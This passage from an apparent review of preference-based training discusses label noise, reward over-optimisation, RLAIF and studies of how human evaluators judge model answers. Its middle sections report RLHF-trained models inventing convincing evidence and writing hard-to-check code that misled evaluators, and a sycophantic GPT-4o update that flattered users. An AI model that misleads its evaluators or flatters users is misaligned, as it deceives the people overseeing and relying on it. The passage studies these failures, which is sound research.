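If the noise and the true quality have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above the mean is, on average, only 2 points better than the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing a higher score never lowers the expected quality. Since the gold score did fall in the experiment, independent normal noise cannot be the whole cause. The researchers mainly attribute the fall to patterns that hold in the training data but not beyond it. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, the proxy may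 keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful.

The same pattern appeared in later experiments without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgements to estimate the gold score. Penalising length during training did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Lambert reports the same pattern in training runs generally, with the reward rising while other evaluations peak and then decline. He lists verbose, confident-sounding answers among the typical results.

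In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional labels postpone the decline. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, it would be only about 40% larger with 300,000 comparisons than with 600. Their theory also implies that a developer with fewer labels should stop optimising sooner, because the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

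Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% of which differed from the clean labels. The growth pattern persisted with a slightly looser fit. The flip formula predicts this, because under Bradley–Terry noise the better answer remains the more likely choice on every pair. But they only selected or reweighted existing answers and trained no policy, and all their labels came from a model.

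### What happens to policies trained on noisy labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) at Google deliberately corrupted preference data for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. They used DPO to train a T5 policy with 770 million parameters on this data, and used a larger T5 model as the gold reward model. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's answer had a higher gold score than the starting model's.

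Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%. This accelerating decline is consistent with the flip formula, by which a noisy dataset is about as informative as a clean one 16% of its size at 30% noise, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%, at least where preferences are weak.

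Yang Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label noise and concluded that the rate of noise matters rather than the kind. The first kind flipped every label with equal probability, the second flipped labels more often when the gold scores were close, and the third added normally distributed errors to the gold scores before comparing them. In all three, the better answer remains the more likely choice on every pair as long as the overall error rate is below 50%. The experiment therefore shows that several kinds of random error do similar damage, but it did not test systematic errors like those of annotator B, who usually picks the worse answer on hard pairs.

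In experiments on other models, policies also tolerated moderate random noise, to varying degrees. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a policy trained with DPO on a planning dataset won 83.0% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L when 10% of the labels were flipped, 81.5% at 20% and 79.6% at 30%. The starting model won 47.7%. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, report a larger drop for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Flipping 20% of the labels cut its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.1% to 25.1%. Three other runs on clean labels varied by less than three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

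The effect of labelling errors depends on the task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human annotators made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons of game play. Simulated mistakes at those rates had little effect on performance in most games but severely reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

Experiments that inject label noise can also underestimate the harm it does when the supposedly clean labels already contain errors. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) adds that injected noise sometimes improves the trained model, because it makes the model less likely to fit accidental patterns in a small dataset.

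Cho and colleagues also made the comparison missing from the Google experiment. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the HH-RLHF data with labels flipped either at random or according to answer length. The length-based flips taught the model that shorter answers are better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand noise.

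| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Flipping labels by length did more harm in every case than flipping the same share at random. Flipping 10% by length hurt plain DPO more than flipping 40% at random. Small differences mean little, since plain DPO did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. The figures also measure how well the model ranks existing answers, not the quality of the answers it writes. Even so, they are the most direct evidence here that two sets of labels with the same error rate can produce very different models.

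Systematic errors can be less harmful than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 with graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the ratings made almost no difference. Randomising half the labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench to 75.7%, and randomising all of them lowered it to 53.2%, close to chance. A shift in how annotators use the scale probably has little effect because it leaves most pairs in the same order. B's errors are harmful because they reverse the order on one kind of pair.

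### What noise-robust losses assume

Researchers have designed many losses to reduce the effect of wrong labels. The simplest correction runs the flip formula backwards. If a developer knows ε, she can recover the clean probability as P = (P' − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The corresponding loss for each pair is

[(1 − ε) · loss(recorded order) − ε · loss(reverse order)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. It removes the shrinkage in the reward differences but doesn't restore the lost information, so the developer still needs more labels.

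The correction assumes that the flip rate is below one half and the same for every pair. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) explicitly assumes a single noise rate between zero and one half. This assumption holds for annotator A but not for annotator B. A developer who knew only B's overall error rate would set ε to 35%. On hard pairs, where B picks the better answer 30% of the time, the formula gives an impossible clean probability of (0.30 − 0.35)/0.30, or −17%. In training, the corrected loss would keep raising the wrong answer's score without limit, making B's reward model worse on the pairs it already ranks backwards.

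Other methods give less weight to suspicious pairs and don't need to know the flip rate, but they depend on the errors looking different from the rest of the data. Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, reduces the weight of a pair if a small change to the model greatly weakens its preference between the two answers. With 20% random flips, wrong labels made up 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs and 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth, so most of the pairs GAPO discounted were correctly labelled. GAPO outperformed Dr. DPO at every rate of length-based flips, but at 40% it ranked only 52.0% of test pairs correctly, the same as plain DPO.

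Filtering has a similar limit. Yang Gao and colleagues discarded pairs whose gold scores were too close to give a confident preference. This improved the policy when the close pairs were the noisy ones, even though it removed more than half of the data, but it did not help with uniform flips. It also relied on the gold reward model, which a developer would not have. A filter based on B's own reward model would keep many of his wrong labels on hard pairs, because that model assigns them fairly high probability.

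The gains from correcting for label noise vary, even when the noise is random. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a method that merges earlier versions of the policy into the reference model raised the win rate at 30% noise from 53.2% to 58.9%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tested three established corrections on reward models trained with flipped labels. The best one raised the share of variation explained from 39.5% to 42.4% on UltraFeedback. On the planning dataset, a variant of DPO that trains on graded labels instead of all-or-nothing choices did about ten points worse than plain DPO at every noise rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that plain DPO beat the robust methods without added noise, but that its own robust loss performed best as noise increased.

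Knowing how B's errors vary would solve the problem. If the developer knew that B is wrong on 70% of hard pairs, the same formula would give (0.30 − 0.70)/(1 − 1.40), or 100%, and recover the correct order. But she would need gold labels for a sample of hard pairs to learn that figure, and a way to recognise other hard pairs to apply it.

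## What people miss when they judge answers beyond their own ability

Annotator B, who prefers the wrong answer on 70% of hard pairs, is invented. For real annotators to do similar damage, models must write answers that people can't judge, and people's mistakes must favour the worse answer. The evidence for the second condition comes from a few experiments, and other researchers dispute the best known one.

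### Where models outperform the people who would grade them

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports its scores on expert-level tests. Astra answered 96.0% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly and solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of specialist questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, below the 65.0% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

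OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests. According to an unsigned leaderboard, insidejob.pages.dev's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), experts with doctorates score 69.7% on GPQA Diamond and non-experts get most of its questions wrong. That figure is rough, but it would have to be far too low for the typical expert to match Astra.

These tests have answer keys, so nobody has to judge the answers. They show that models produce correct answers more often than most potential annotators would, but not whether those annotators could recognise a correct answer. Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Hardly anyone could have found that proof, but specialists can check it line by line, like the student with the two proofs. HealthBench Professional, a test of answers about health, is closer to an annotator's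 work. Astra scored 63.4% on it, and the test's standard procedure already uses a model, GPT-5.4, as the grader.

Experts still seem to write better answers than AI models to questions about business decisions. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 professionals write 413 questions based on cases they had worked on in Europe. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten points a good answer should cover, such as consulting the works council before a staffing decision in Germany. Two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer counted as a solution if it covered at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the six models, solving 56.9% of the questions, followed by GPT-5.5 with 51.3%. On 33 of the questions, the graders also saw an answer by a human expert.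 They counted 92.4% of these as solutions and ranked the human answer first 74% of the time.

The study probably overstates the human lead. Question writers had to rewrite each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model covered no more than 60% of the points, and no similar filter removed questions that people found easy. The same writers also provided the human answers, so they knew what the graders would look for. The study also doesn't measure how accurately experts judge, because it used their judgements as the standard.

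### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged a model's answers before and after it went through RLHF. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a QuALITY story, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. They could write their own tests and run the program.

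The gold labels came from people without a time limit. Three to five readers had decided the correct answer to each reading question, and a correct program had to pass all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the original model or the trained one.

The models had 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One was trained on human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two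 easiest tests in the collection. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than correctness did (0.49).

The table gives percentages before and after training, except for the approval column, which gives the rise in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
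|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance, so labels like theirs would mislead a model.

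Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the change. Evaluators also used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain it either.

Training changed the wrong answers. The original reading model often contradicted itself, in one case defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it made up passages full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper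 functions, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. An annotator comparing the two would probably have preferred the trained model's program, even though it failed more of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, accuracy improved and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose far less than under the flawed reward. The flawed reward therefore seems to be responsible, though the comparison used only 160 of the questions. The evaluators also judged one answer at a time, and people might make fewer mistakes when they can compare two.

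### The dispute over how Wen and colleagues trained their models

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. The reward models for the reading task never received the story, so their scores could reflect how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was correct. The model being trained received only the short opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena run, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

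They then repeated that run with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, and had the model argue before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original run it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate for guessing between two options. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They lacked the computing time to test whether the newer model or the new prompt made the difference.

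They looked at the programming task only briefly. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and were cut short. The training setup also limited programs to 384 tokens, or word pieces, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that companies smaller than the frontier laboratories may not be able to afford long inputs. They also left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention this choice, and that the human judges in the earlier study it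 was modelled on had other help in judging the arguments.

Neither side repeated the human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, but their corrections don't affect the finding that people approved many more wrong answers once a model had learned to argue well. A reward model without the story lacks the fact it needs to judge the answer, as did the lay annotator with the two medical answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when labellers can't judge an answer than of how often they can't.

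### What raters reward besides correctness

A confident tone can hide factual errors even when a model hasn't been trained to score well with human judges. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed crowd workers news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, while another marked specific errors. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because people can spot a refusal at a glance but have to look up a fact.

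In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used their own labels as the expert standard. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers thought they contained more. On average, tone led the crowd workers to rank cautious and ordinary answers the wrong way round for accuracy, much as annotator B does with hard pairs.

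More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues suspected that RLHF makes models more assertive, since Meta's Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of rated quality. This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in much more than their use of RLHF, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

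Studies of answer length show the same preference for style. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Wen and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

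Raters also reward agreement with their own views. Hosking and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) for the finding that training on preferences can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of the truth.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

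The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it followed the users' ratings. The update reached all users on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version.

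The users' main problem was that they rated answers before they could see the effects, rather than that they lacked knowledge. A person who asks whether to quit her job can tell that she likes an enthusiastic answer, but she rates it before she knows how the decision turns out. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A single flattering answer may also look harmless, and the pattern only becomes obvious over many conversations. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing this pattern because they spent a long time with each new model.

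It is hard to tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed the model's use of memory and its training data at the same time and published no experiment that separates the causes. It also called its explanation an early assessment. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice, but they consider annotator feedback importantly different. One reason to agree is that a paid annotator follows guidelines and usually has no personal stake in hearing that her plan is good.

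### What experts, time, tools and narrower questions restore

Developers can respond to these problems by hiring better judges or making the judging easier. Researchers have tested each remedy on only a few kinds of task, and the remedies differ widely in cost.

Expertise helped Hosking and colleagues find factual errors that crowd workers had missed in short texts, but they don't report how long this took. On longer and more open questions, experts need a lot of time and often disagree. In *EuroExec*, each expert needed about five hours to grade the six models' answers to one question, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours. Ranking six answers gives 15 preference labels, so each label took about twenty minutes of an expert's time, at least four times as long as annotators took in the Skywork project. Two experts' rankings of the same answers had a Kendall correlation of 0.34.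 Ignoring ties, this means they put a pair in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This disagreement does not necessarily mean that the experts were wrong, because two good managers may reasonably prefer different plans. Arnal and colleagues regard the diversity of their graders' opinions as information worth keeping. But for a developer who needs one label per pair, the disagreement acts like a high rate of random error, and she would need several experts per pair to learn which answer most experts prefer.

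More time works well when the text contains the deciding fact. For example, untimed readers of the QuALITY stories far outperform the time-limited readers Bowman and colleagues tested. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute verdict. At that rate, a full reading of fifteen to thirty minutes would cost $15 to $30, though one reading could cover several questions about the same story. Wen and colleagues used only one time limit per task, so they can't show how quickly errors would fall if people had longer to examine a persuasive argument.

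In the programming task, evaluators could run every program and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict, but they still approved 47.9% of the wrong programs after the model was trained with RLHF. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version had been almost perfect at finding programs that a model had deliberately sabotaged, but on the RLHF-trained model the detector did little better than guessing. Written critiques and debates between models are more ambitious aids, and they have produced more encouraging results in some settings.

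Asking narrower questions has had mixed results. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers about one type of error at a time, and the assertive tone still misled them. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The crowd workers marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, neither of which depends on the prompt. Their poor general impression of the answer had apparently affected how they judged specific errors. Hosking and colleagues expect that clearer instructions and trained annotators would reduce this effect, but they didn't test that.

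In *EuroExec*, two experts' scores for the same answer correlated at 0.52 when they used a checklist and 0.29 when they used the general rubric. This is probably because a grader has to know the fact to answer a question such as "Is this factually correct?", whereas a checklist lists what to look for. But someone who knows the subject has to write a new checklist for every question, and better agreement doesn't guarantee that the checklist is right.

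The programming task also shows why checking isn't always much easier than producing. Rejecting a program takes only one failed test, and the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's programs handled simple cases correctly, so an evaluator needed to test a case that the program got wrong. To find one, she had to work out where the program might fail, which requires much of the understanding needed to solve the problem herself. The full set of tests would have exposed the errors automatically, but the people who wrote it had no time limit.

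## How reinforcement learning from AI feedback works and how it compares with human feedback

When one expert label takes twenty minutes, a developer has a strong reason to ask a language model instead. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI labeller compares pairs of answers, and the rest of the training can stay the same. Researchers first used AI feedback to save human labour on judgements that people could make themselves, and the best-known comparison with human feedback covers tasks of that kind.

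### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a chat model to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answer as harmful. Instead of collecting those labels, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

The researchers started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. When asked to help hack a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They told the model to point out what was harmful about its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against hacking. They repeated this critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time.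 They then took a model that had only learned to predict text and fine-tuned it on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. The model could therefore improve an answer without correctly identifying what was wrong with it.

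To create the preference labels, the researchers next had the fine-tuned model write two answers to each harmful prompt. They gave both to an AI labeller as options A and B of a multiple-choice question, together with a principle. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label came from the probabilities the labeller gave to the two letters, rescaled to add up to 1, rather than from a single verdict. If it gave A a probability of 0.45 and B 0.15, for example, the label would be 0.45/0.60, or 75% for A.

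Training on these percentages worked much better than training on labels rounded to 0% or 100%. When the labeller reasoned in writing before choosing, it usually gave one option nearly 100%. The researchers limited those labels to between 40% and 60%, because without the limit the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

Only the harmlessness labels came from a model. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the starting model's helpfulness training had used human labels too. People wrote the principles, the worked examples in the labeller's prompt and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues said their long-term aim was to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it.

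Crowd workers then talked with the finished models, compared their answers, and found the model trained with AI feedback less harmful than the models trained on human labels at the same level of helpfulness. It almost never dodged a sensitive question, whereas the earlier models often gave stock refusals. But with too much training, the model over-optimised the reward learned from the AI labeller. It became preachy and started telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

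The comparison with human labels was uneven. When Anthropic collected its human harmlessness labels, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer, and they often chose a refusal. In the final test, it told workers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question if both were equally harmless. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the human-feedback model was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on. The experiment shows that AI labels can train a model to be harmless, but not that they are better than human labels collected under the same instructions. AI feedback also has a practical advantage, because a developer who changes her mind about refusals can rewrite a principle and relabel every pair without hiring anyone.

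### How Lee and colleagues turned a model's output into labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained some policies on human labels and others on AI labels for the same three tasks, which were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They then asked people which policy wrote better answers.

To compare two summaries of a post, the researchers gave the labeller a prompt containing a description of what makes a summary good, the post and both summaries, and asked it to explain which was better. They added its explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=". They then read the probabilities that the next token would be "1" or "2" and scaled them to add up to 100%.

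The order of the summaries affected these probabilities. The researchers showed the labeller each pair in both orders and counted how often it preferred the same position both times. PaLM 2 Large, the biggest of the three Google models they tested, did so on 18% of pairs, usually favouring the first summary. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so on 56%, almost always favouring the second.

They averaged the probabilities from the two orders to cancel this position bias. If the labeller gives summary A 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 60% for A. A labeller that responds only to position might give A 90% and then 10%, which averages to 50%. Averaging stops the order from favouring either summary, but in the second case the label doesn't show which summary is better.

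The reward model learned from the percentages directly. If q is the labeller's probability for A and Δ is the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B), the loss for the pair is

loss = −q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−Δ).

As with many noisy labels on one pair, the loss for a soft label q is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability equals q, which happens at a reward difference of Δ = log(q / (1 − q)). The best difference is 0 for a 50% label, 0.41 for a 60% label and 2.94 for a 95% label. An all-or-nothing label has no finite optimum, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. Soft labels therefore pass on the labeller's uncertainty, which is useful as long as the labeller is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

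With the best prompts, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of the summary pairs, 69.1% of the helpful pairs and 72.1% of the harmless pairs. Lee and colleagues compare the summary result with an earlier estimate that human annotators agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of summary pairs. The comparison may make the model look better than it is, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

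More elaborate prompting often reduced agreement. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the labels from 16 different explanations lowered it from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much the explanations varied.

### The results

In the main experiment, PaLM 2 Large supplied the AI labels. The policies and reward models were all PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so the labeller was much larger than the model it helped to train. The summary data contained 92,000 pairs, and each dialogue task had over 40,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. For summaries and helpful dialogue, evaluators ranked the policies' answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the trained policy to the fine-tuned baseline it started from. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, and they marked 64% of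 the baseline's answers as harmless.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate over baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate over baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue, harmless rate | 88% | 76% |
| Harmless dialogue, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

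The differences in win rate were not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred the AI-feedback policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The adjusted figures estimate the win rates if all the answers had been equally long. For summaries, the adjustment removes more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline, because both had learned to write summaries over 20% longer. The two kinds of feedback still perform about equally, but neither improved the summaries as much as the raw figures suggest.

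AI feedback did significantly better than human feedback on harmless dialogue. Lee and colleagues don't establish why, and their measure doesn't show whether the answers were also more useful, since an evaluator could mark an unhelpful refusal as harmless.

The reward models' accuracy would have predicted a different result. Those trained on human labels matched unseen human labels more often than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmless dialogue. This test favoured them because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. As with annotator B, a reward model can predict its own annotators' labels well without leading to a better policy.

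AI judgement also influenced the human-feedback policies. Lee and colleagues chose the final version of every policy partly by asking a language model which version did best against the baseline, and partly by reading roughly a dozen answers. Using the same judge for the human-feedback and AI-feedback policies may have made them more alike.

They also repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller. Its labels matched human ones on only 62.7% of pairs, but the policy trained on them beat the baseline 68% of the time. The length-adjusted win rate was 59%, the same as with the large labeller. This suggests that a labeller doesn't have to be larger than the policy, although other researchers attribute much of the gain from AI feedback to stronger labellers.

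Combining human and AI labels didn't help when Lee and colleagues tried it, though they tested it only on summaries. A policy whose reward model had learned from both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. The AI labelled the same pairs that people had already labelled, so the reward model got no new answers to learn from. The researchers suggest collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then asking people to compare the improved policy's answers.

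### Scoring answers without a reward model

A reward model usually learns from answers that the starting policy wrote. As the policy changes, its answers look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues avoided this with a variant called direct RLAIF, in which the AI labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so there are no preference pairs and no reward model.

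The score is an average over the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10).

If the labeller assigns a probability of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Using only the most likely rating would give 7, and many answers of slightly different quality would receive the same reward. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1.

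With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller, direct RLAIF beat the baseline on 74% of summaries. Evaluators preferred its summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same labeller's preferences, or 56% after adjustment for length. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the labeller and the starting policy were the same model. A model can therefore improve by judging its own answers, at least on a task where it judges better than it writes.

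In the direct method, the labeller must score every answer the policy produces during reinforcement learning, whereas in the standard method it finishes its work before that stage begins. A large labeller may then need too much computing power, and Lee and colleagues used the small one for this reason. The direct method avoids over-optimisation caused by a stale reward model, but the policy optimises directly against the labeller and can exploit its weaknesses.

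### What the labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a summary pair cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with a human annotator in 2023. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's prices, although their own labels came from PaLM 2. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the explanation 61, and they doubled the cost because the model labelled each pair in both orders. They based the human figure on Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words for the 304 words an annotator had to read. At these prices, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people.

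The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and hiring experts, so it probably understates the saving on specialist questions. The gap has since grown to more than a hundred to one, according to Lambert's 2026 figures of less than a cent per label for a frontier model and at least a dollar for a person. These prices don't account for the quality of the labels. AI labels did save money on summaries, where they produced an equally good policy, but they would save nothing on medical questions if they all repeated the same mistake.

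### What equal win rates show

The experiment suggests that, for short summaries and everyday dialogue, a developer could replace ordinary human labels with labels from a larger model and people would like the resulting policy just as much. People can judge these tasks reasonably well, so the evaluators' preferences are good evidence about which summaries were better. For example, one summary from the human-feedback policy stated that the poster was 20 years old, which the post didn't mention, and an evaluator could discover this by rereading a few paragraphs.

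They would be much weaker evidence about the two answers on combining medicines. Suppose one policy is trained on labels that favour the correct answer, and another on labels that simply favour confident explanations. Lay evaluators who can't tell the difference might rate the two policies equally, or prefer the worse one. Equal win rates would then reflect the evaluators' limits and would not measure the quality of the labels. To compare the policies on such a task, the researchers would need gold labels from experts, a program or later events. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

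The experiment doesn't settle the fourth premise of the ceiling argument, because annotators could see most of what mattered in these pairs. If the AI labeller avoided some human errors, the evaluators may have made those errors themselves and given it no credit for avoiding them. They would also have missed any errors it made that people couldn't see.

Although the two policies were equally popular, Lee and colleagues noticed differences in their writing. The human-feedback policy sometimes invented details where the AI-feedback policy did not, while the AI-feedback policy wrote more run-on sentences. A follow-up with 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample of that size could easily miss a small difference.

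### Written specifications

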